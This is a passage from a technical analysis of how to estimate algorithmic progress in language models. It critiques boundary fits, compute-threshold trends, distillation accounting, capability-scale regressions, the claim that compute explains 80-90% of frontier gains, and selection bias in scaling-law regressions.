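The real test was weaker than this calculation suggests. In the third quarter of 2024, the most common base models accounted for 357 leaderboard entries. Of those, 2% is about 7 models and 3.1% is about 11, a difference that chance alone could produce. The calculation also assumes that every new model benefits from the better methods, but variants of Llama 3 8B, a base model from Meta, made up a large part of the leaderboard in all four periods (167, 113, 156 and 197 entries). These variants all inherit the same old pretraining, so they can't be used to detect improvements in pretraining. The four stable curves are decent evidence against very fast gains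 from post-training on those tests, but a threefold yearly gain in pretraining could easily have gone undetected.

The newly evaluated models allow a longer comparison because they run to March 2026, a year after the leaderboard closed. A threefold yearly gain should have put about 10% of models above the old curves by then. Zhang and colleagues found that the old curves still lay above the best new results on every test except MATH Level 5, where several new models scored above the curve. The boundary on that test rose mainly at high compute and hardly at all for small training runs, as it would if the improvement were scale-dependent.

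This is better evidence of stability than the quarterly fits, but few of the models had new pretraining. Of the 1,346 newly evaluated models whose base families the paper lists, only 171 come from the newer families Qwen3, Gemma 3 and SmolLM3, and all of those are built on base models with 4 billion parameters or fewer.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a curve that depends on parameter count and release date instead of compute. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated upper edge on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% for the earliest models to 94% for the latest. On MMLU-Pro, one of the stable tests, it rose from 15% to 52%. Later models of that size may have trained on more tokens, and so used more compute. In that case, the upper edge at a fixed amount of compute may not have risen. If they didn't use more compute, small changes that no quarterly comparison could detect may have added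 up.

### The least compute for a given score

An analyst can also fix a score and use the boundary to track the least compute any model has used to reach it. If the curve of score against compute moves left without changing shape, the fall in compute at a fixed score reflects the same progress as the rise in score at fixed compute.

Mertens and colleagues estimated how much the compute required to score 15% on MMLU-Pro had fallen, after correcting the score for lucky guesses. Among major developers, it fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP, but this figure compares just two models, Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B. When they included small developers, the required compute fell about 8,000-fold.

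*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which the research institute MIRI published in December 2025 with the full text on the forum LessWrong, extended the method to a range of scores. Its writer took compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from an index that averages ten tests. For each score, the writer kept only the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute over time. Some of the results were:

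| Index score | Models on the line | Period they span | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9-fold |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210-fold |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17-fold |
| 35 | 5 | January to September 2025 | 26-fold |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2-fold |

The median across all the scores was 16-fold a year. The 60-fold figure in the title (57-fold before rounding) is a weighted average of the logarithms, with weights the writer chose by judgement. Removing the line for a score of 45 and keeping the same weights lowers the average to about 25-fold.

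That line starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same band with an estimated tenth of the compute. As the writer acknowledges, algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week. The two companies had been working in parallel, and the less efficient one released its model first. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) gives another example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Compounding that fivefold difference every month would wrongly imply a yearly gain of 5^12, or about 244 million-fold.

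Underestimates of compute bias the result in the same direction, because the method always picks the model with the lowest compute estimate. The LessWrong writer's early versions gave about 200-fold a year, until checks found mistaken estimates for a couple of models.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected in the comments that the result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The writer removed both and still got a weighted average of 44-fold and an unchanged median of 16-fold, and Shah withdrew that objection. He also argued that a method can't be reliable when its estimates range from almost no progress to many thousand-fold a year. That seems right about the individual lines, though the median is more reliable. When *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applied the same method to a different capability score, the results ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold.

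The writer and Shah ended up with similar estimates despite their argument. The writer's overall estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold, while Shah forecast a fall of about 13-fold over the following year for one high score. Both thought threefold was too low for this kind of progress. Shah added that such trends probably overstate it, because later models are more likely to have been tuned to the tests and to reason at length before answering. Long reasoning uses compute when the model runs, which isn't counted in training compute.

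### Who pays for the teacher

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, lowers the compute the small model needs but still requires the large one. Minitron 4B, the end point of the 50-fold fall, is a clear example. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024) describes how Nvidia took a model with 15.6 billion parameters that had been trained on 8 trillion tokens, removed the parts that seemed to matter least, and retrained the rest to imitate the original.

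Retraining the 4.2-billion-parameter model on 94 billion tokens took 6 × 4.2 billion × 94 billion, or about 10^21.4 FLOP, which is the figure used in the trend. The parent model took 6 × 15.6 billion × 8 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP, six times the compute of Flan-UL2, the trend's starting point. Counting the parent's compute in full would therefore change the trend from a 50-fold fall to a sixfold rise.

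Counting all of the parent's training compute against one small model understates the technique's gain, since the parent is itself useful and Nvidia also derived an 8-billion-parameter model from it. Muralidharan and colleagues put the compute saving for all three models together at 1.8-fold, compared with training each from scratch. The same technique therefore gives a 50-fold or a 1.8-fold gain, depending on which models' training compute one counts.

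The LessWrong post has the same problem. As a sanity check, its writer compared Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a later model from the same developer that did better with about an eleventh of the compute. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the smaller model learned from the outputs of larger Qwen3 models, but the comparison leaves out their compute. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a distilled 8-billion-parameter model uses nearly 60,000 times less training compute than a 235-billion-parameter model and slightly beats it on a mathematics exam. The larger model has only about 30 times as many parameters, so the compute figure probably omits the small model's own pretraining as well as its teacher's.

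Distillation doesn't explain all of the efficiency gain, however. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which uses a different method, estimates in its main analysis that efficiency grew about sixfold a year when known distilled models were excluded and fivefold when they were included. Developers often don't disclose distillation, so the sixfold estimate may still include some distilled models.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

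The LessWrong writer sees no reason to exclude distilled models, because the post is about how soon others can reach a capability with less compute once someone has reached it. Followers can normally learn from existing models without having to train them again. For a government worried about how quickly a dangerous capability will spread, the relevant number is the follower's compute.

Progress at the frontier concerns how far better methods raise the best achievable score for a given growth in compute. Unlike the leader, a follower can copy a stronger model. It also knows that the goal is possible, and often something about how the leader reached it. The first model to reach a score may have used far more compute than it needed, as Grok 3 apparently did, in which case part of the follower's saving comes from avoiding that excess.

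Mertens and colleagues found that the least compute needed for a modest score fell 50-fold, while the compute of the best-scoring model rose about 5,000-fold, from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. Their regression attributes 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute.

Methods appear to matter more in comparisons at a fixed amount of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared models that had been at the frontier with later ones that used about the same training compute. The best scores at fixed compute rose by a median of 0.4 units a year on the paper's capability scale, while the frontier as a whole, where compute also grew, rose by 0.55. The individual estimates ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 and most used fewer than ten models, so the comparison can't establish how much of the frontier's progress would have happened without more compute. But it is evidence against treating Zhang and colleagues'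 stable curves as a fixed ceiling on capability in general.

Compute can still limit progress at the frontier even when the compute needed to catch up falls steeply. If followers advance mainly by learning from stronger models, the next advance at the frontier still requires someone to train a stronger model first.

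## Regressions that divide progress between compute and everything else

An analyst can use a regression to try to divide an improvement between compute and other causes, which a boundary fit doesn't do. The analyst writes an equation in which performance depends on compute, release date and perhaps the developer, then finds the constants that best fit all the models, whereas a boundary fit uses only those near the upper edge. Any improvement over time that compute doesn't explain counts as algorithmic progress.

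### A scaling law that improves every year

For their 2024 study, Ho and colleagues took the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and replaced the number of parameters N and tokens D with "effective" amounts that grow with the publication year Y:

N_eff = N · exp(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · exp(b(Y − Y₀))

Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the yearly rates at which better methods increase the effectiveness of each parameter and each token. Compute is about 6ND, so better methods increase effective compute at the rate a + b, and the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every ln 2/(a + b) years.

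The team gathered results, mostly from about 200 published papers, for more than 400 language models on three standard collections of text. About 231 models had all the details needed for the equation. The team compared some 90 versions of the equation by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. In the preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a gain of about 2.7-fold a year (1.8-fold to 6.3-fold).

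This rate, extended over 2014 to 2023, implies that better methods had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Training compute itself grew about a million-fold over the same years, so it accounts for 58% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive. They did not directly observe even a 10,000-fold gain, partly because nobody in 2014 trained a model large enough to compare. The calculation also assumes that an improvement saves the same fraction of compute in a small training run as in a large one.

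They divided the improvement in performance itself using Shapley values, a game-theory method for sharing credit among factors that act together. Suppose a model's error is 100. More compute alone would cut it to 40, better methods alone would cut it to 70, and both together would cut it to 28. If compute comes first, it removes 60 points and methods remove the other 12. If methods come first, they remove 30 and compute removes 42. Each factor's Shapley value is its average over both orders, which gives compute 51 of the 72 points (71%) and methods 21 (29%).

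By this measure, larger models and datasets accounted for 60–95% of the gains and better methods for 5–40%. The split depends on which models are compared. Scaling accounted for 81% of the gains between a 2012 network and GPT-3, but 59% between the same network and one from 2016, before the large increases in spending.

These figures are less certain than the original interval suggests. Anson Ho later wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that updated data widened the interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year, but the central estimate stayed at about threefold. Ho also reported that small changes to the fitting procedure could shift the attribution of most of the gain from better use of data to better use of parameters. Versions of the equation in which the exponents change over time predicted the left-out models almost as well as the preferred version, so the data can't rule out scale-dependent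 improvement. The equation also assumes that every developer has the same efficiency on a given date, which Whitfill argues could badly distort the result.

### One scale for many tests

Loss on Wikipedia text is a poor guide to whether a model can write software, and most harder tests last only a year or two before the best models approach full marks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets around this by putting many tests on one scale, with the equation

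score = σ(α · (capability − difficulty))

Each model has a capability, and each test has a difficulty and a slope α. The difference between capability and difficulty is multiplied by α, and the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty therefore scores 50%. Some models were scored on both easy and hard tests, which links the tests and allows comparisons between models that have no test in common. The fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. It estimated GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65, on a scale where zero is the difficulty of an older common-sense test.

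A second equation relates capability to training compute:

capability = k · ln(compute) + b

Here k measures the benefit of more compute, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. To avoid crediting compute with the effect of better methods, the researchers estimated k separately within three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each generation share a training recipe but differ in size. The estimates averaged 0.168, so ten times more compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. With k fixed at that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

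This result is very sensitive to k because k is in the denominator of an exponent. The table shows the result when k is estimated from a single generation of four models and when it is estimated from all the models.

| Basis for k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly efficiency gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
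| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold (7 to 50) |
| All models, ignoring release date | 0.22 | 0.21 | 2.7-fold (1.1 to 6.5) |
| All models, with release date in the regression | about 0.12 | 0.37 | 20-fold (7 to 40) |

The last two rows show how hard it is to divide progress between compute and everything else using all the models. A regression that ignores the date attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute, so its estimate of k is too high. Adding the date cuts k almost in half (the 0.12 is implied by the other two figures in that row), but compute and the date mostly rose together, so their effects are hard to separate. Estimating k within a family avoids this problem but relies on very few models.

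The sixfold figure also depends on the assumption that progress raises b but does not change k, so a new method saves the same fraction of compute at 10^21 FLOP as at 10^25 FLOP. If newer methods make compute more productive, k rises and the fraction saved grows with scale. The researchers say they had too little data to test this.

The estimate implies a rise of about 0.3 units a year at fixed compute, compared with 0.55 for the frontier as a whole. Better methods and data would then account for a little over half of progress at the frontier. But the rise at fixed compute ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units across the Llama generations, so the share could be anywhere from about a fifth to nine-tenths.

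### Adding the developer

Mertens and colleagues arrived at a much larger share for compute. They collected MMLU-Pro scores for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted the equation

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β · log₁₀(compute) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the score after a correction for lucky guesses. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 at 50% and about 2.2 at 90%, so a one-point gain raises it more near the top of the scale than in the middle. β is the increase in log-odds from ten times more compute. δ depends on which of three periods the model came out in and measures progress that all developers share. ν is specific to the developer and covers everything that makes its models better or worse than others from the same period with the same compute, including private methods, better data and larger models used as teachers. The remainder, ε, is specific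 to each model.

Any of these effects can be converted into a compute-equivalent gain. A period effect δ is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(δ/β). With all 809 models, β is 0.789 and the effect of the last period, compared with the first, is 0.692, so shared progress was equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5. The effect of the middle period is 0.702, so the regression shows no further shared progress after mid-2024.

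Compute efficiency varied more between developers than between periods. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute and Microsoft got about 61 times as much. The estimate for OpenAI is about tenfold, but its standard error is nearly as large as the effect. Some of the largest gains probably reflect what the models were trained on. Nvidia, whose estimate is similar to Microsoft's, distilled its Minitron models from a larger model. Epoch AI's newsletter essay cites Microsoft's Phi models as an example of how synthetic text can save compute.

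Mertens and colleagues also used Shapley values to divide the variation in scores among the 809 models. Compute explains 32% of it, the developer 14% and the release period about 7%, which leaves 47% to the individual model. An improvement that every developer adopts at once raises all the scores but adds little to the differences between them, so shared progress may have been important despite the release period's small share.

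### Where the 80–90% comes from

The paper's best-known claim is that scale alone explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, as MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, summarizes it in *3 Questions* (2026). The figure is based on two models. Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best in the first period, scored 30.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last, scored 84.6%. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the first score and 88% of the second to compute.

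Dividing up a score in this way requires choosing a starting point for compute, because a logarithm has no natural zero. With the paper's coefficients, counting from about 10^18 FLOP reproduces both percentages, while counting from 10^22 FLOP would give 52% and 81%. The change between the two models is a better measure because the starting point cancels out.

The score rose by 2.5 in log-odds from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. The paper estimates that Llama 2 70B used 10^23.9 FLOP and GPT-4.5 used 10^27.6, a difference of 3.7 tenfold increases. Each tenfold increase adds 0.789, so compute contributed 2.9, more than the whole gain. Shared progress added 0.7, and the difference between the developers added 0.3. The model effect subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 did worse for its compute than OpenAI's other models, while Llama 2 70B did better for its compute than Meta's other models.

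The same table of coefficients includes separate regressions for ten major developers, and for the larger and smaller halves of their models.

| Sample | Models | Gain per tenfold step in compute (β) | Effect of the last period (δ) | Shared gain, 10^(δ/β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 809 | 0.789 | 0.692 | 7.5-fold |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.885 | 0.307 | 2.2-fold |
| Major developers, smaller models | 61 | 1.096 | 0.257 | 1.7-fold |
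| Major developers, larger models | 61 | 0.467 | 0.799 | 51-fold |

The last row is the most relevant to the frontier. With its slope, increasing compute about 5,000 times (3.7 tenfold steps) contributes 1.7 of the 2.5 log-odds, or about 68%. With that much more compute, Meta's 2023 recipe would score 89% under the pooled slope, which is higher than GPT-4.5's score, but only 71% under the slope for large models.

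The estimate of a 51-fold gain is very imprecise. If the errors in the slope and the period effect are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 2-fold to 1,300-fold. Chance could also account for the difference between the two slopes. Random errors in the compute figures flatten a slope by scattering the points horizontally. This effect is strongest for large models, whose compute outsiders often have to guess, so the true slope for those models may be steeper than 0.467. Compute remains the largest single contributor under either slope, but the claim that it explains the whole gain depends on applying a slope estimated mostly from smaller models to the two largest steps in the data.

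Mertens and colleagues tested whether the slope changed over time. Their estimate rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but the increase was smaller than its standard error. They reasonably conclude that there is no evidence of a change. However, the data are also compatible with a slope that became a third flatter or four-fifths steeper, so the result only weakly supports treating the gain from better methods as the same at every scale. Their other checks, which used different curves for the score and finer divisions of time, gave similar results. On a test of competition mathematics, compute explained 75% of the first top score and 73% of the last, and the shared gain was 11-fold.

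### How much compute GPT-4.5 used

OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute. The figure of 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 4 × 10^27, comes from LifeArchitect.ai, a website where the analyst Alan D. Thompson estimates the size of undisclosed models. Thompson (2026) says the estimates combine prices, hardware, rumours, private contacts and benchmark results, including jumps on MMLU-Pro. This makes the regression partly circular, because if a high MMLU-Pro score raises the compute estimate, the estimate will then appear to explain the score.

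Thompson has had some success with this method. Estimates of 3 trillion parameters for xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 matched the figure the company's chief executive later gave. But compute also depends on the number of training tokens, which Thompson first estimates by multiplying the parameter estimate by a typical ratio of tokens to parameters. An error in the parameter estimate can therefore enter the compute figure twice.

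Other estimates are much lower. In a breakdown of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At about 35% of the chips' rated speed, which is typical for large training runs, that is between 1 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Even 100,000 chips running at full rated speed for 165 days would give only 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP. Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips. Epoch AI has listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run.

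A separate list of large models from Epoch AI gives a still lower estimate for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That estimate is no better for this purpose, because Epoch AI inferred it from the model's benchmark scores. The estimate based on chips is the most useful of the three because it doesn't depend on the model's performance.

The next table shows how much of the gain from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 would come from compute under each figure. It uses the midpoint on a logarithmic scale of the chip-based range, and the published slopes without adjustment.

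| Basis of the estimate for GPT-4.5 | Training compute (FLOP) | Tenfold steps above Llama 2 70B | Share of gain, slope for all models | Share of gain, slope for large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson | 10^27.6 | 3.7 | 115% | 68% |
| Chips and duration | 10^26.4 | 2.5 | 78% | 46% |
| Benchmark scores | 10^25.8 | 1.9 | 59% | 35% |

Refitting the regression with less compute for GPT-4.5 would probably steepen the slope for large models, so the lower figures in the last column are likely too low. Assuming 10^26.4 FLOP for GPT-4.5 also shrinks its model effect from −1.3 to about −0.4, so it no longer looks so oddly inefficient.

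Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the outside estimates are very uncertain, and repeated the analysis without the 16 models that rely on them. The best remaining model in the last period is DeepSeek-V3, which scored 73.2%. They report contributions of 1.5 from compute, 0.7 from shared progress, −0.3 from the developer and −0.7 from the model. These add up to 1.2, but the table gives a total of 2.5, and the two scores imply 1.84. If 1.84 is right, compute still accounts for about four-fifths of the gain.

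But DeepSeek-V3's compute figure also looks too high. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters to process each token. DeepSeek reported 671 billion total parameters, 37 billion of them used per token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The paper's figure of 10^25.8 FLOP is what 6ND gives with all 671 billion parameters. Researchers normally count only the parameters used per token, which gives 10^24.5 FLOP. That puts DeepSeek-V3 only 0.6 orders of magnitude above Llama 2 70B in compute, so at the pooled slope compute contributes about 0.5 of the 1.84 log-odds, or roughly a quarter.

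The same overcount would help explain why DeepSeek ranks as the least efficient of the ten major developers. It could also affect the figure for GPT-4.5 if that model uses a mixture of experts, since total and active parameters can differ tenfold, as Thompson notes.

### The models left out

Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They did so because this uses compute the data don't record, so a regression on training compute alone would make the models look too efficient. When they included the ten models, frontier progress depended less on scale, but compute was still the largest factor.

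With reasoning models excluded, "frontier" in the 80–90% claim means the best models of an older type, at a time when the leading developers were already getting better results from reasoning models. On the scale of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, below the 2.28 of OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o1. Every model that advanced the frontier on that scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

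Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning methods cut the pretraining compute needed to reach a given performance roughly tenfold. In the regression on all 809 models, a tenfold saving corresponds to a gain of 0.79 log-odds, nearly a third of the gain from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks, very likely with less training compute.

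*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes reasoning models but relates their scores only to training compute, so its estimate of algorithmic progress can include gains that come from using more compute to generate longer answers.

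## Why compute, data, algorithms and time are hard to separate

Ho and colleagues' regression does not account for differences in efficiency between developers. In an August 2025 note, Whitfill showed that these differences can bias the estimated rate of progress in either direction.

### When developers choose scale knowing their methods

To keep the algebra short, Whitfill drops model size and irreducible loss from the scaling law. A model's loss L then depends on its training tokens D, its year Y and the quality of its developer's methods:

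ln L = constant − β·ln D − β·g·(Y − Y₀) − β·ε

Here β measures how strongly extra tokens lower the loss. The rate of progress, g, is how fast the average developer learns to get more out of each token. ε is how far one developer's methods are ahead of that year's average, with a negative value meaning they are behind. Researchers can see L, D and Y but not ε, so the regression leaves it out.

Leaving it out does no harm if ε is unrelated to D. But developers choose D after seeing how well their methods work, so the two are probably related. Let r be the average rise in ε that goes with each one-unit rise in ln D among models from the same year. The regression credits the tokens with the effect of both, and estimates

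β̂ = β(1 + r)

This error carries over to the trend. If ln D grows by s a year, ln L really falls by β(g + s) a year. The regression has to reproduce that total fall however it divides the credit, so β̂(ĝ + s) = β(g + s), and the estimated rate of progress is

ĝ = (g + s)/(1 + r) − s

If developers with better methods use more data, r is positive and the regression understates progress. If they use less data, r is negative and it overstates progress. (The result assumes that datasets grow, that progress is positive and that r is above −1.)

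Suppose better methods double the value of a token every year, and developers triple their tokens every year. Suppose also that in any one year, developers with ten times the tokens get twice as much out of each token. A tenfold increase in tokens then appears to have the effect of a twentyfold increase, so r is 0.30, and the true doubling from better methods appears as a gain of only 1.3-fold a year. If developers with ten times the tokens instead get half as much out of each, r is −0.30 and the doubling appears as a 4.3-fold gain.

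Whitfill gives plausible reasons why the correlation between the size of a company's dataset and the quality of its methods could be positive or negative. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, which would make the correlation positive. But a company whose methods are already good enough to lead the market has less reason to pay for more data, which would make it negative.

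To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill simulated models with the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' sample, and set true progress at 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% when the correlation between ε and ln D was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. Whitfill warns against taking these numbers too seriously, because they depend on an assumption about how much methods vary between developers.

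### The factor of nine

Whitfill also looked for evidence of this bias. In experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, β is about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated 0.04 from published models. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to β, so replacing 0.04 with 0.37 would reduce it to about a ninth. Whitfill calls this "very much a first-pass argument", since the two estimates could differ for many reasons besides selection.

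Whitfill's theorem suggests that selection can't explain most of the gap. Swapping the exponent corrects the denominator, but selection also biases the numerator. The two simulation results fit the formula above if datasets in the sample grew about 2.6-fold a year, which makes s about 0.95. Ho and colleagues' coefficients put ĝ for data at about 0.9. If selection accounted for the whole gap, 1 + r would be 0.04/0.37, or 0.11, and true progress would be 0.11 × (0.9 + 0.95) − 0.95, or about −0.75, meaning that methods lost about half their effectiveness every year. For progress to be positive, the true exponent in this simplified model has to be below about 0.08.

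Even a smaller amount of selection would matter a lot. If the true exponent is 0.06, the 0.9 falls to about 0.28, and the yearly gain in data efficiency falls from 2.5-fold to 1.3-fold.

Much of the remaining gap between the exponents may arise because they measure different things. The experimental exponent applies only to the part of the loss above the irreducible minimum, while Ho and colleagues' preferred equation has no such minimum. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 10 billion training tokens, Besiroglu and colleagues' full equation predicts that 10% more tokens would cut the loss by 0.6%. Whitfill's simplified equation gives a cut of 0.4% with the observational exponent of 0.04 and 3.5% with the experimental exponent of 0.37. The observational exponent therefore gives a result much closer to the full experimental equation than the ninefold gap between the exponents suggests.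 Ho and colleagues tried adding a minimum and got similar exponents, but they could not estimate the minimum well from their data. They attribute the low exponents mainly to the range of their data. About 80% of their models with known compute lie between roughly 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, and over much of that range scaling laws with low and high exponents have similar slopes.

In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho, the study's joint first author, called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" but still thought that efficiency improves several-fold a year, with a best guess of 10-fold and an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Ho's main reason is that several different approaches give fast rates, but their agreement is limited support because nearly all of them use released models and could share the same bias. Ho also points out that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than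 GPT-3 on MMLU, a standard knowledge test, with the same training compute, which implies a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. This comparison avoids the regression, but it covers only one pair of models, and the newer one may have had more training on that kind of test.

### Other errors, and which way they push

Newer models tend to use more compute, so a regression that omits release date understates progress, and one that includes both compute and date estimates their separate effects imprecisely. If the correlation between the two is 0.9, the standard error of each effect is 2.3 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated.

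Including the date in a regression introduces a different bias if some methods save more compute in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models have grown 4.1-fold a year. Applying existing methods at larger scale therefore produces steady gains, which a regression can wrongly attribute to new discoveries. That error overstates how much progress would happen without more compute.

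Random errors in compute figures have the same effect. Suppose the true compute of models released at about the same time has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and outsiders' estimates are typically off by half an order of magnitude. The measured slope is then 1/(1 + 0.5²), or 80%, of the true one. In Mertens and colleagues' regression, correcting the slope by that amount would cut the shared gain from 7.5-fold to about 5-fold, before any correction to the period effect.

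Other errors in compute estimates are systematic. Published figures usually cover only the final training run. The policy analyst Gregory Allen noted in written testimony to a US House of Representatives committee that the roughly $5 million reported for a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek left out hundreds of earlier experiments, post-training and the cost of running the model. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) leaves open whether larger runs need proportionally more preparation, so the direction of this error is unclear. According to the paper, developers are also likely to optimise their most expensive runs more carefully, which would make compute look more effective than it is.

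Developers don't release every model they train. Suppose they release only models that score at least 40, and that scores are normally distributed around the average for each model size, with a standard deviation of 10. If the average small model scores 35 and the average large one 60, the released small models average 46.4 and the released large ones 60.6. The benefit of scale then looks like about 14 points instead of 25. But if developers drop large runs that disappoint, the benefit looks too big.

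Post-training compute is mostly missing from public data. If it has grown over time, a regression on pretraining compute will count its benefits as algorithmic progress. The compute a model uses to answer questions causes a similar problem. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested models from several generations and found that later models usually scored higher at the largest token budget and often needed fewer tokens to begin solving tasks. A new model's lead over an old one therefore depends partly on how many tokens the tester allows.

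Saturated tests hide differences among the best models, which tend to be both the newest and the most expensive. This makes the effects of both compute and better methods look too small. Converting scores to log-odds helps only if a perfect score is possible, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that errors in a test can make the highest achievable score lower than 100%.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) provides the best evidence on targeted tests. It compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At equal pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 percentage points on MMLU and by 19 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. It then briefly trained every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics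 problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on both tests, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Giving the practice material only to older models recreated the gap, with gains of 9 and 22 points. Memorised test questions are an unlikely explanation, because on two other tests the newer models had no significant lead in the usual format but had one when the same questions were rewritten as multiple choice.

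This suggests that much of what looked like better use of compute was practice at a type of question. Such practice counts as progress under a definition that includes better data, but it may not carry over to other tasks. The finding may also be relevant to Mertens and colleagues' estimate. All of the shared progress they estimate appears between models released up to September 2023 and those released later, close to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' dividing line. Mertens and colleagues measured it on MMLU-Pro, one of five further tests that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say have the same problem.

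Distillation also makes progress look faster, and excluding models known to be distilled may not solve this, even at the frontier. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* mentions that OpenAI's o3 may have been partly distilled from GPT-4.5.

### What a boundary fit changes

Fitting the upper edge of the data reduces some of these errors and worsens others.

| Source of error | Effect of a boundary fit | Reason |
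|---|---|---|
| Developers with weak methods | Reduces it | Their models fall below the edge |
| Best methods concentrated in large or small runs | Leaves it | The edge still tilts toward those runs |
| Compute and date rising together | Leaves it | Only a separate edge for each period helps |
| Errors in compute figures | Worsens it | Models with underestimated compute pull the edge up |
| Weak models never released | Reduces it | They would have been below the edge anyway |
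| Missing post-training compute | Often worsens it | The top models probably had more or better post-training |
| Saturated tests | Worsens it | The best models reach the ceiling first |
| Targeted tests | Often worsens it | Models with the most practice rise to the edge |
| Distillation | Often worsens it | Students raise the edge at low compute |

Even the 98th-percentile curve that Zhang and colleagues use does not correct for a practice that most developers have adopted, such as training on exam-style questions. Distillation makes the curve look flatter because it raises scores most at low compute, and an analyst could mistake that for diminishing returns to compute.

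### Comparing like with like

One statistical remedy, the developer effect, removes any advantage that a company keeps throughout the period, but not one that changes. A company that finds a better recipe halfway through can still use that knowledge to choose its next model's size, so Whitfill's problem also arises within a single company. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold spread in efficiency within developers, and a 186-fold spread on competition mathematics, so these changes could be large.

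Their regression also applies the remedy to only 122 of the 809 models, those from the ten developers that have their own constants. The other 687 share three constants, one each for small, medium and large developers, so most comparisons are still between companies.

A stricter method, comparing models within a family, largely removes selection from the estimated effect of compute, but not from the estimate of progress, which still requires comparing one family with another. The evidence is also limited, because even with distilled models included, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* could add only one family, Qwen 2.5, to its three generations of Llama.

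Even within a model family, the split between parameters and training tokens can distort the result. Davidson and colleagues point out that Google's PaLM-540B had too little training data for its size. The family's larger models therefore gained less from compute than they would have with enough data, which makes any improvement measured against them look more valuable than it is.

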